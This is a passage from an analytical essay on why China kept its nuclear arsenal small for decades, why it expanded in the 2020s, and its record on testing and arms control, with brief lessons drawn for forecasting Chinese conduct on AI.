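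Li's description fits the early decades better than assured retaliation does. He cites a classic estimate that about 100 surviving weapons would be enough to deter a nuclear attack. In 1985 China had only about 150 in total, and an enemy had a good chance of destroying the missiles that carried them in their caves and silos, so retaliation was far from assured. But a country thinking of blackmailing China could not be certain of destroying every missile, and that uncertainty might have been enough to deter it. By 2010, 46 years after China's first nuclear test, Fravel and Medeiros believed that it had arguably achieved a credible second strike against all its nuclear adversaries.

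### The rival explanations

At least five explanations are in circulation. They overlap, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Why the arsenal stayed small | What to expect if conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' beliefs | A few weapons are enough to prevent attack and blackmail | Wealth makes little difference; threats to retaliation bring more weapons |
| Limits on the military | Officers lacked the training and standing to ask for more | Growth as the military gains both |
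| Poverty and technical weakness | China could not afford or build more | Growth as soon as money and skill allow |
| Main adversary | A small force could hit Soviet cities, and the United States was friendly | Growth when a more demanding adversary appears |
| Moral posture | A small arsenal made China look better than the superpowers | The same speeches, whatever happens to the arsenal |

#### Leaders' beliefs

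Chinese leaders repeatedly said that a few weapons were enough. In 1958 Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. He reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six atomic bombs, nobody could bomb his cities. Zhou Enlai wanted a few excellent weapons and thought extra ones were a waste of money. In 1981 General Zhang Aiping, soon to be defense minister, ranked reliability, survival and quick preparation above accuracy in the force's requirements, and said the aim was not to match the enemy's numbers.

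Fravel and Medeiros base their main explanation on statements like these, which give independent evidence of what China's leaders thought. They point out that an earlier scholar had inferred the leaders' beliefs from how few weapons China had. Beliefs inferred this way can't explain why the arsenal was small, because its size is the evidence for them.

I think the best evidence would be a leader saying in advance when China would stop expanding its arsenal, and China then stopping. Deng Xiaoping's case comes close to this.

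In 1978 Deng Xiaoping told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing nuclear weapons once it had the power to counterattack. Within ten years China had stopped producing fissile material for them.

The quotations are imperfect evidence. The Party chose which ones to publish, and leaders made many of the remarks to foreign visitors, whom they wanted to impress or reassure. The line about six bombs comes third-hand, from Malraux through Richard Nixon's memoirs. No known document explains why a handful of warheads would be enough to frighten a superpower. Deng's position was conditional, since he also said in 1981, "We will have more if they have more."

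In 2010 Fravel and Medeiros saw little evidence that China planned a significant expansion, for example to more than 500 warheads. It now has an estimated 620. They failed to foresee this growth, though they had also written that China linked the size of its force to American missile defenses. China may well have kept its belief in "enough" while raising the number it considered enough. That would preserve the explanation but weaken it, because a belief compatible with both 120 warheads and 620 doesn't predict very much.

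#### Limits on the military

For a long time China had hardly anyone whose job was to think about how to use nuclear weapons. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Party and state, the authorized staff of the Academy of Military Science fell from 1,000 to 300. Zhao reports that between 1969 and 1971 about 90 percent of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians at the weapons program's research and manufacturing facilities were persecuted. The missile force opened its first headquarters office for academic research in 1978, and its first systematic study of nuclear operations appeared in the mid-1980s, more than twenty years after China's first nuclear test.

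Until then, the missile force looked after the missiles, while weapons scientists decided what to build based on their reading of Mao's and Deng's general remarks. Officers who might have argued for a larger arsenal had little training in strategy and no standing to question the leaders' views. Many could not tell their families what they specialized in.

This explains the lack of doctrine well, but it explains the small number of weapons less well. By the 1990s the military had regained its expertise and had a growing budget. Fravel and Medeiros report that the strategists who wanted options for limited nuclear war were heard but lost the argument. The arsenal stayed small even though there were now people who could argue for a bigger one.

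The military remained subordinate to the Party even after it overcame its ignorance, but this subordination preserves restraint only while the top leader wants it. Because officers cannot override him, he can also expand the arsenal if he chooses. Zhao thinks the military had wanted greater nuclear capabilities for decades and faces few barriers to getting them under Xi.

#### Poverty and technical weakness

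Poverty mattered at the start. A financial crisis in 1956 led China to reconsider the Lanzhou plant, and in 1957 it kept the plant but made it much smaller. The early missiles were crude, and a shortage of money may explain why the DF-5, a large and complicated rocket, took so long to develop.

China could have afforded to build more of the weapons it already had. Fravel and Medeiros note that official defense spending took between 14 and 26 percent of the government's budget from 1967 to 1982. The DF-3 and DF-4 missiles were already developed and in service, so China could have produced them in large numbers, but it didn't. It also had the neutron bomb and did not deploy it, although the weapon was well suited to use against Soviet tank columns.

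China also had enough material for a larger arsenal. Zhang estimates that it has about 2.9 ± 0.6 tons of plutonium for weapons, nearly all of it presumably produced before the reactors closed. At four kilograms a warhead, a common rule of thumb, that would be enough for about 700 warheads, several times as many as China then had. China also has about 14 tons of highly enriched uranium.

Poverty becomes a weaker explanation for the small arsenal from the late 1990s, as China's economy and military budget grew quickly. China spent the money on weapons for a war over Taiwan, and its conventionally armed missiles went from a few hundred to perhaps 1,500. The nuclear arsenal barely grew, so for at least a decade China could afford many more warheads but did not build them.

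Mao's remark about the beggar and the king suggests a better version of the argument. China may have kept its arsenal small because it could not hope to catch the superpowers and saw no point in spending heavily on a failed attempt. Parity remained out of reach into the 2000s, and this would explain why the arsenal grew once parity was imaginable. It does not explain why China stopped at half the size of the British or French arsenal, when it could easily have matched either.

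Deng also made the cuts because money was limited and he wanted the economy to come first. He expected no large world war for twenty years. Li Bin says in Li and Zhao that security needs very often yield to economic development in Chinese policy debates, more readily than in American ones. That may be a lasting habit, but it favors restraint only with technologies that hold back growth, and many people expect AI to speed growth up.

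#### The main adversary

Zhang's explanation accounts for more of the details than the others do. It explains why the program turned toward Soviet targets after 1969, why production stopped when it did, and why China went so long with almost no weapons that could hit the United States. It also explains the later growth without assuming that China's leaders changed their minds about what nuclear weapons are for.

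The belief that a small arsenal was enough may not fully explain China's restraint in the 1980s. In his 2017 history, Zhang connects the end of fissile material production with economic reform and Deng's confidence that no big war was coming. Leaders could have closed the plants because they thought they had enough warheads or because they wanted the money for something else. Both motives were probably at work, and the available sources do not show how much each contributed.

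The second period is the roughly fifteen years before 2011. China and the United States had a serious confrontation over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and by then the Soviet Union no longer existed. China responded by increasing its intercontinental missiles from four in the early 1990s to as many as 40 in 2009, but its total number of warheads hardly changed. Zhang dates the change of main adversary to after 2011, which fits the timing of the buildup, perhaps too neatly. Such a date is hard to confirm because leaders rarely announce when they change their minds about an enemy.

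An adversary also does not determine the size of an arsenal by itself. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and leaders with different ideas might have wanted thousands of their own in response. China's leaders thought that being able to hit back at some cities was enough. How many weapons that took depended on the adversary, so the leaders' beliefs and the adversary together explain the arsenal's size better than either does alone.

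#### Moral posture

Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, is more suspicious. He sees four motives behind Chinese nuclear policy: moral posturing, matching forces to threats or goals, adding to national power, and seeking the status of a great power. He thinks only the posturing even arguably favors restraint. He grants that Deng's relative restraint was almost reassuring, but suspects it served ambitions that would later become destabilizing.

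He is right that China has used its small arsenal for propaganda, but propaganda is a weak explanation for the arsenal's size. China could have made the same speeches with 400 safer warheads and still looked modest beside the superpowers. Instead, it took the large risk of relying for decades on missiles that might not have survived a first strike.

The other motives Ford proposes do not all imply more weapons, either. One of his examples of matching forces to threats is a minimal deterrent against Soviet or American attack. If China was pursuing power and status, it should have built a larger arsenal in the 1990s and 2000s, when it was getting richer and cared a good deal about its standing. It may have been biding its time, but a theory in which a small arsenal and a large one both count as signs of ambition is hard to test. Ford admits that so little is known about Chinese nuclear thinking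 that the evidence often permits several interpretations.

The Chinese government attributes its restraint to principle and culture, but that doesn't explain why the arsenal roughly quadrupled between 2009 and 2025, when Chinese culture did not change much.

### Did China's leaders fear catastrophe?

This list does not include horror among China's leaders at what nuclear weapons could do, because that explanation does not fit Mao. It would have been the most encouraging one for anyone hoping for caution with AI.

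Mao was willing to contemplate a nuclear war that killed half of humanity if it brought the total victory of socialism. Zhao writes that this recklessness alarmed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev so much that he stopped helping China with the bomb. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Mao used editorials in the People's Daily to attack Khrushchev for making peace with Washington.

Some of Mao's dismissive talk about nuclear weapons was surely bluster. A leader without them has good reason to call them paper tigers, and Stalin had said much the same when only the Americans had the bomb. In private Mao could sound different, as when he told the Soviet ambassador that the outcome of an atomic war was unimaginable. But if he was bluffing, the bluff helped lose him a prototype bomb. Mao was also the leader who first decided that a few weapons were enough. He could believe that without any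 special dread of nuclear war, because he was judging what it takes to deter an enemy.

The program's conduct does not suggest unusual care either. The authorities rushed the DF-3 warhead into production and never told the soldiers who supported the test site about the risks of radiation. Deng was much more careful than Mao about war. His officials gave up tactical weapons because such weapons would have made nuclear use too easy, which shows real caution about escalation. But that caution came with a change of leader, so it is poor evidence of a disposition that all Chinese leaders share.

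### Disposition or circumstance

China has outgrown its poverty and its military's lack of expertise, and its main adversary has changed. To the extent that these circumstances kept the arsenal small, China's nuclear restraint is weak evidence of how it would treat another technology.

Chinese leaders from Mao through Deng and Jiang Zemin to at least Hu Jintao believed that a few nuclear weapons were enough. This was a lasting disposition, which held through great changes in China's wealth and enemies. But the reasoning behind it was specific to nuclear weapons. One bomb can destroy a city, so the hundredth adds much less than the first. Leaders would apply the same belief to another technology only if they thought it also had a point beyond which more is useless.

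Li Bin describes a habit that could apply more easily to AI. In Li and Zhao he argues that Chinese officials dread "technical lagging", in which another country masters a military technology that China has not. They respond by mastering it too, but not necessarily deploying it. China did this with the neutron bomb. When the United States began a missile defense program in 1983, China launched a broad high-technology research plan, partly to keep track of the American program. Because this habit allows for restraint in deployment but not in research, it would help with a technology that is dangerous mainly once someone deploys it, but could make matters worse with advanced AI, where much of the danger may come earlier.

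The second premise therefore holds only in a narrow form. China's leaders did have a lasting idea of how many nuclear weapons were enough, and they applied it to whichever enemy they feared most. There is little sign that they were cautious about dangerous technology in general. The rival argument from opportunism is also weaker, since a government that takes every advantage it can afford would have built many more warheads in the 2000s. China instead bought conventional missiles, which it thought it might actually use.

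## The nuclear expansion of the 2020s

In the 2000s China could have afforded many more nuclear warheads, but it bought conventional missiles instead. It has since expanded its nuclear arsenal. Zhang estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, mostly on missiles that could not reach the American mainland. It now has an estimated 620, along with some 320 new missile silos in its northern deserts, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

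The expansion is the best evidence for the view that China is restrained only while it is weak. But a government that wants only the ability to retaliate might also build quickly if its enemy became better at destroying its missiles. The expansion's implications for AI therefore depend on why China is building more weapons.

### Counting the warheads

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so every figure is an outside estimate. Kristensen and colleagues study satellite images, military parades and official documents to work out how many launchers China has and which of them have a nuclear role. This method alone does not produce their estimate of 620 warheads. They can match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos whose contents they cannot see. The best-known independent estimate therefore depends partly on the Pentagon's, and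 the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it appears. Kristensen and colleagues warn that estimates of China's forces can influence one another in this way.

The starting figure is uncertain too. The Pentagon put the arsenal in the low 200s in 2020, which would mean the arsenal has roughly tripled since then. Zhang's figure of 290 would mean it has slightly more than doubled.

The arsenal's growth seems to have slowed recently. The Pentagon reported more than 400 warheads in 2022, more than 500 in 2023 and more than 600 in 2024. It later said the total had stayed in the low 600s because production had slowed. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that China added only about 20 warheads during 2025.

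In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, does not believe the slowdown is real. He asks how China could be filling its new silos with missiles while making fewer warheads to put on them. A plausible answer from Kristensen and colleagues is that China probably made warheads in advance for missiles it is still deploying. Schneider instead blames Chinese disinformation, "deep state" analysis or both, but offers no direct evidence of either.

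### The silo fields

China began building three silo fields in March 2020, and researchers outside government found them in satellite images the next year. Kristensen and colleagues count 120 silos at Yumen in Gansu province, 110 at Hami in Xinjiang and 90 at Yulin, near the city of Ordos. The silos are about three kilometers apart, presumably so that an attacker would need at least one warhead for each. They are too far inland for American conventional cruise missiles to reach. China is building another 30 silos in the mountains for its older DF-5 missiles. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's and equal about three quarters of the American intercontinental missile force.

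It is much less clear what the silos contain. In December 2025 the Pentagon said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the desert silos. *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields* (Ali 2025) had reported the finding from a draft, and noted that Beijing calls reports of a buildup attempts to "smear and defame China". Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading. Crews may have done the work when no commercial satellite was overhead, and Korda suggests that the Pentagon may have relied on informants or intercepted communications. Many silos must still be empty in any case, because the Pentagon estimates that China has 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles.

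A missile in a silo also does not necessarily carry a warhead. Kristensen and Korda think China keeps perhaps 34 warheads at most with its operational forces and the rest in storage.

According to American intelligence reports from early 2024, some of the silos had lids that would not open properly because of corruption. That April and May, workers put covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, and Kristensen and colleagues believe the covers hid repairs. Xi Jinping had already started purging the Rocket Force, the service that operates China's land-based missiles. Officers from the navy and the air force replaced its commander and political commissar in July 2023, and the defense minister was removed that October. The Pentagon thinks the corruption investigation probably led to repairs that improved the silos. For a while, though, foreign estimates of China's power included silos that might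 have been useless in a war.

### Submarines, bombers and regional missiles

China has six submarines that carry nuclear missiles, with 12 launch tubes each. In principle, submarines are the safest place for a retaliatory force because they can hide, but China's are noisy. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first of them were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian boats. The Chinese submarines' new JL-3 missile flies about 10,000 kilometers, enough to reach the northwestern United States from China's northern waters but not from the South China Sea, near their main base. To threaten Washington, D.C., a submarine would have to sail past Japan. A quieter class of submarine is behind schedule.

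The air force regained its nuclear mission in about 2018, after decades without an active one. Kristensen and colleagues know of one unit, with perhaps 20 bombers that each carry a single ballistic missile. China is developing a long-range stealth bomber, but in February 2026 the general in charge of America's bombers called the country "a regional bomber force at best".

China has also greatly expanded its regional missile force. The DF-26 can reach Guam and can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The Pentagon counted 18 launchers in 2018 and now counts 300. Kristensen and colleagues assign the DF-26 about 100 nuclear warheads but consider that number very uncertain. The Pentagon also believes that China is probably developing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, less than that of the Hiroshima bomb. A need to retaliate against American cities explains these regional weapons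 less well than it explains the silos.

### Launch on warning

A silo cannot move, and the United States knows where China's silos are. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, models an attack on them by American submarine-launched missiles. Even if China filled all 320 silos in the new fields with armed missiles, only two or three would survive in the model, less than 1 percent. The silos therefore make the most sense if China plans to fire their missiles before the attack arrives.

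China has been acquiring the means to launch on warning. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, found that it already had everything it needed for a rudimentary version of this posture, including early-warning systems and forces on alert. The Pentagon counted five early-warning satellites in early 2025. According to Korda, the Pentagon assesses that these satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three or four minutes. Such a missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to China, though one fired from a nearby submarine would take much less.

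The Rocket Force has also practiced launching before an incoming missile hits. In a November 2021 exercise, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would hit it in five minutes, and the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot instead of evacuating, which was the usual drill. Kristensen and colleagues note that outside observers don't know whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles. In December 2024 the military fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center, as a force would if it expected to lose its missiles within minutes.

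The danger is a false alarm. To guard against one, American and Russian procedures require confirmation from two kinds of sensor, usually a satellite that sees the heat of a launch and a radar that tracks the missile. Specialists disagree about whether China has this safeguard. The Pentagon thinks that China's large radars can probably confirm what its satellites see. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, conclude that China probably lacks the safeguard. They also expect China to reduce the risk of false alarms with better technology and to avoid political or regulatory safeguards that would slow its response. If they are right, this is an unfavorable precedent for AI, where many proposed safeguards are rules that slow developers down.

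Launch on warning also fits badly with how China has controlled its weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* (2023), the Party's top leadership committee and the Central Military Commission must both agree before nuclear forces go on alert. China has accepted a more vulnerable arsenal to keep this kind of control. But Hans Kristensen, whom the Center for Global Security Research cites, thinks leaders would have only a couple of minutes to deliberate on a warning. Two committees could hardly meet in that time. Xi would have to decide almost alone or let officers decide for him, and the Center doubts he trusts them enough for that.

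Chinese officials used to object to launch on warning. In 2019 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said that it would violate no first use and called on all nuclear states to give it up. Military writers had claimed in 2013 that the two were compatible, and their view seems to have prevailed. Kristensen and colleagues, however, think China may only want the option of dispersing its forces and launching quickly in a crisis. They point out that the United States and Russia have long had similar systems, which both countries call stabilizing. Either way, China has at least partly adopted a dangerous practice that it condemned when it lacked the technology for it.

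### Forecasts that missed

To go from 620 warheads in January 2026 to 1,000 in 2030, China would have to add 75 to 95 a year, depending on whether it gets there at the end or the start of that year. It managed that pace between 2020 and 2024 but fell far short in 2025. Korda still finds the Pentagon's projection increasingly plausible, given the number of silos.

A shortage of nuclear material should not prevent the expansion. Kristensen and colleagues think that existing stocks could support about 1,000 warheads but not many more. By one estimate, two new reactors at Xiapu could produce over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at four kilograms each. China insists that the reactors are for civilian use, and some experts call reactors of this type a very inefficient way to make bomb material. But China has not reported its civilian plutonium stocks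 to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017, which weakens its claim. Zhang considers nuclear material a weaker limit on the arsenal than people often assume.

In 2022 the Pentagon projected that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, but it has not repeated that figure in any report since. Kristensen and colleagues calculated that it could have come from extending the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. Such a projection is reasonable as a warning, but it provides no information about what China's leaders want.

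American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal were much too high while the arsenal was stable, then too low once it began to expand. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice what the Pentagon counted that year. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the arsenal to double within a decade, but it doubled in about two years. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate", but that is not true of the estimates from the 1980s and 1990s.

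### The case for survivability

Zhang thinks that China's standard is still a reliable capacity to strike back, but that its main adversary is now the United States. A force sized to strike Soviet cities could not meet that standard, because American weapons were getting better at finding and destroying missiles, and American defenses might stop the few that survived. According to Zhang, China's leaders decided the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

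The CSIS model supports him on the vulnerability of the silos, and the writings of Chinese strategists are also consistent with his account. The Center for Global Security Research found that they describe China as a "medium nuclear power" that needs to be able to retaliate securely, and treat the Soviet Union's arms race with the United States as a warning. It cites a 2023 survey of Chinese writings that found nobody calling for parity. This evidence is weaker than it would be in a more open country, since Chinese strategists do not decide how many missiles to build and cannot publish freely.

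Zhang expects the extent of the buildup to depend heavily on which missile defenses and counterforce weapons the United States builds. He would be wrong if the United States limited both in a way that China could verify and China still kept building at the same pace.

### An unchanged standard and a larger force

A simple formula shows how much larger a retaliatory force may have to become when an enemy's sensors and defenses improve. Suppose a country wants k warheads to reach their targets after it has suffered a first strike. A share s of its force survives the strike, and a share q of the survivors gets through the enemy's missile defenses. The force it needs is then:

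N = k / (s × q)

The numbers below are purely illustrative. They take k = 4, the number of hydrogen bombs that Mao thought would destroy West Germany.

| Situation | Share surviving (s) | Share getting through (q) | Warheads needed (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attacker, thin defenses | 0.2 | 0.8 | 25 |
| Attacker finds more of the missiles | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 |
| Its defenses improve as well | 0.05 | 0.4 | 200 |
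| Same attacker and defenses, but half the missiles launch on warning | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 |

The survival rate falls by three-quarters between the first row and the third, and the share getting through falls by half. The country therefore needs eight times as many warheads, even though its leaders still want four to arrive.

The formula gives only an average, and a nervous planner would want a margin above it. It also assumes that the survival rate does not depend on the size of the force, but a large force can have a higher survival rate because the attacker runs short of warheads to aim at it. The attacker can respond by building more warheads, which lowers the survival rate again. Two governments could keep building in response to each other even if neither wanted an advantage.

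This makes China's claim to keep a "minimum" arsenal very hard to disprove. China has never said what k is, and the values of s and q depend on secret American capabilities, on what Chinese planners believe about them, and on what they fear the United States will have in twenty years. With the shares in the third row, about 12 of 620 warheads would arrive, three times as many as the example requires. With those in the first row, 99 would arrive, nearly twenty-five times as many as required. The Arms Control Association's article notes that the Chinese military describes its ideal force as "lean and effective", a phrase that never meant a fixed number. Planning this way may be sensible, but it means that China's public promise places almost no limit on the size of its arsenal.

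Some evidence would count against the view that China is expanding its arsenal only to be able to retaliate. As the last row shows, a country that can launch on warning, before its missiles are hit, needs fewer of them. If China gets a warning system its leaders trust and keeps adding warheads at the pace of the early 2020s, retaliation alone will become a poor explanation. The small warheads for regional missiles already fit that explanation awkwardly, although some Chinese strategists say China needs them to answer a limited American nuclear strike in kind.

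### The case for politics

Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, accepts that American weapons worry Chinese planners but gives four reasons for doubting that they are the main cause of the buildup.

One argument against American capabilities as the cause is that they improved gradually and fairly openly, while China's expansion was sudden. China had not responded this way in 1983, when Ronald Reagan announced a program to shield the country from missiles, or in 2002, when George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting such defenses. The formula weakens this argument. When s is already small, a modest further drop can double the force a country needs, so gradual American progress could lead to an abrupt Chinese response. The formula would not explain why the response came so late, though the change of adversary Zhang describes might.

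Zhao's second reason is that silos are an expensive answer to missile defense. China could have concentrated on decoys, maneuvering missiles, or attacks from directions that American radars cover poorly. Russia had the same worry and developed exotic new missiles instead of building hundreds of silos, though it was also bound by a treaty and already had a large arsenal. Zhao concedes that silos can help against a disarming first strike, so his objection applies only to the missile-defense half of the survivability case.

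His third reason is that the buildup surprised China's own nuclear experts. Shortly before foreigners discovered the silos, senior specialists, including military ones, were still arguing that the deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvement. The Center for Global Security Research recounts that in May 2020 the editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times called for a much stronger nuclear force. Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force researcher, publicly scolded people for hyping the subject and warned that expansion would only set off an arms race. China had begun building the silo fields two months earlier. It is hard to believe that a purely technical problem became so urgent without the country's leading technical experts noticing, though perhaps they had not seen the secret assessments.

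Finally, China did not publicly blame American weapons for its buildup. State media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later said that China was modernizing its arsenal for "reliability and safety reasons". Zhao argues that if American weapons had forced China to build, it should have said so and put pressure on the United States. But China is secretive about all its nuclear forces, so the lack of such a statement is only weak evidence that American weapons were not the cause.

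In Zhao's own explanation, Xi foresaw growing tension with the United States and believed a larger arsenal would lead American leaders to recognize that the balance of power had shifted, accept the legitimacy of Communist Party rule and settle for peaceful coexistence. As relations worsened, Xi came to see the United States as a threat to China's political survival and sped up the buildup. Zhao sees both insecurity and ambition behind the buildup, and he describes the resulting policy as less coherent than before and less closely tied to any particular military need.

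Chinese sources support the view that a wish for status contributed to the expansion, but that wish cannot explain the timing. In 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's great-power status, and a 2020 military textbook teaches that strategic deterrence can sometimes achieve political goals directly. Xi's predecessors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao also wanted a nuclear force that matched China's standing, yet they kept the arsenal small. Xi's greater fear of the United States and his greater power over everyone who could have objected might together explain the timing.

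Zhao's explanation is the less comfortable one for American policymakers. If China is building weapons to earn respect, limiting interceptors will not satisfy its government, and an American buildup in response may convince Xi that he was right to feel threatened.

### The case for parity or coercion

Many US officials believe China wants an arsenal as large as America's, or wants to use nuclear threats to get its way. In October 2025 President Trump said China's arsenal would equal America's in five years. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told a UN disarmament conference in February 2026 that China might reach parity "within the next four or five years".

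This is hard to believe as a claim about warheads. The United States has about 3,700 in its stockpile, and China would need to add more than 600 a year to match that in five years, about six times its fastest recent pace. The higher forecasts are even harder to believe. Schneider quotes one of between 6,328 and 8,260 Chinese warheads by 2035, which is oddly precise given that nobody can observe the number even today. American officials sometimes answer that parity is not only about numbers, and they have a point by some other measures. Kristensen and Korda calculate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, though many of them are empty.

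Coercion is the more serious worry because it does not require parity. In a war over Taiwan, a secure Chinese arsenal could make American leaders hesitate to intervene or to strike targets in China, even if China never threatened to use nuclear weapons first. Smaller warheads on accurate regional missiles would add to that effect. The Center for Global Security Research sees growing confidence among Chinese writers that a limited nuclear exchange would stay limited. However, it did not find the increase in exercises with nuclear-armed DF-26s that it would expect if China were preparing to fight such a war.

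A force that can reliably retaliate protects China from nuclear blackmail and also gives it more freedom to use conventional force. Outsiders cannot tell from the silos which of these benefits China's leaders value more, and the leaders may not have had to choose. The survivability explanation best fits the kind of threat China says it faces, while Zhao's explanation best accounts for the speed and secrecy of the response. There is least evidence that China seeks parity in warheads, but it has set no upper limit on its arsenal, so parity remains a possible long-run goal.

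### What the 2015 forecast got wrong

Cunningham and Fravel's study of Chinese military texts is among the most careful in the field. In December 2015, they judged in the Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* that China was "unlikely to dramatically increase its relatively small nuclear force". They expected a modest expansion, more sophisticated missiles, better early warning and some ambiguity about no first use. They reasoned that China feared the cost of an arms race more than the risk of nuclear escalation in a crisis, and that the ambiguity let it manage with fewer weapons.

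The forecast was right that China would improve its missiles and warning systems, and it correctly identified the American programs that worried Chinese strategists. China also still has its no-first-use pledge. But the forecast was wrong about the size of the arsenal, which has more than doubled. If Zhang's dates are correct, China's leaders were deciding on the scale of the new force at about the time the forecast appeared.

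Analysts who were right about the pledge deserve only partial credit. Repeating a pledge in peacetime is easy, while keeping the arsenal small would have meant accepting a risk that Xi evidently no longer wanted to accept. The doctrine they studied also never specified how many weapons China needed, and its writers did not make the decision to expand. The Center for Global Security Research reports that the 2020 edition of one military textbook dropped references to limits on China's nuclear forces that had appeared in the 2017 edition, so the later edition seems to have followed events.

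Forecasts about AI that start from China's declared principles could fail in the same way. A promise to keep AI safe and under human control leaves "safe" as open to interpretation as "minimum". How much testing is enough depends on how dangerous officials think a model is and how far ahead they think the Americans are, and both judgments can change while the promise stays the same. Sincere concern among Chinese AI scientists would not make these forecasts reliable either, since China's nuclear experts sincerely favored a small arsenal before the expansion.

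American analysts expected the worst in 1984 and 1999 and were wrong too, so always expecting the worst would be a mistake. A more useful forecast would name the circumstances in which China is likely to become less cautious. Cunningham and Fravel had already identified the American weapons that might make China want a larger force, but they underestimated how much a leader with Xi's power and fears would build in response.

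## China's record on nuclear testing, proliferation and arms control

China's nuclear arsenal is no longer small, but the country has kept its no-first-use pledge. Governments can also show restraint by ending nuclear tests, refusing to help other countries build the bomb, and letting foreigners check their promises. Over the decades, China has accepted real limits on testing and exports, but almost no measures that would let outsiders inspect its nuclear forces.

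### The end of testing in 1996

China last tested a nuclear weapon on July 29, 1996. It then announced a moratorium and, that September, signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. *Holding the line* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, marked the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary by praising its "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

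Stopping put China at a disadvantage because the ban preserved a large American and Russian lead in data from past tests, which weapons designers use to check their computer simulations. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), China had conducted 45 tests, against 1,054 for the United States and 715 for the Soviet Union, and had recorded them with cruder instruments.

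But China stopped testing later than the Soviet Union, which paused its tests in 1990, and the United States, which paused in 1992. China kept testing during the treaty negotiations, and Kristensen and colleagues write that its tests in the 1990s helped develop the warhead that now arms its DF-31 missiles. France likewise finished a last series of tests, in the Pacific, before it signed. Both countries accepted the ban once they had most of what they needed from testing.

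China has never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. China is understandably reluctant to bind itself more tightly than the United States, but the delay also keeps the treaty's inspection system from operating. During the negotiations, China also tried to make inspections harder to approve. It wanted each one to need approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive council, but settled for 30 votes.

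### The disputed event of June 22, 2020

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting secret nuclear explosions, including one on June 22, 2020. His speech, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said the Chinese military had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

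American officials had previously expressed only "concerns" about the Lop Nur test site in China's western desert. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes the speech as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations under the treaty. Countries that sign a treaty are supposed to avoid undermining it even before they ratify it.

China's Foreign Ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The timing made that reply plausible, though it didn't show that the charge was false. The previous October, President Trump had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned the order just before making the accusation.

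The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has a worldwide network of sensors that can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more. On the day of the speech, the CTBTO (2026) said it had found nothing that looked like a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. Eleven days later, it added that its network had picked up two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans had named. Both were far below the 500-ton level and too weak for the CTBTO to establish their cause. The two statements are compatible, though Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the CTBTO did not mention the events at first.

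NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, examined the signal independently. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, producing mostly compressional waves, while a slipping fault also produces strong shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. The signal had strong compressional waves, as an explosion would. But NORSAR had only one good station recording it, in Kazakhstan, and small earthquakes can look similar when recorded by a single station. Its head of seismology told NPR that the evidence was not conclusive and a natural event was still possible (Connecticut Public, 2026).

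Nobody knows exactly where the events occurred, either. SWP places them beneath the test site, but Osugi points out that the CTBTO's coordinates are well over 100 kilometers away from it. SWP also suggests that the second signal came from a cavity collapsing after an explosion, which would require both signals to come from the same place. The CTBTO's locations for the two signals are about 60 kilometers apart. These locations are uncertain enough that the signals could still have come from the same place, but they don't support SWP's theory.

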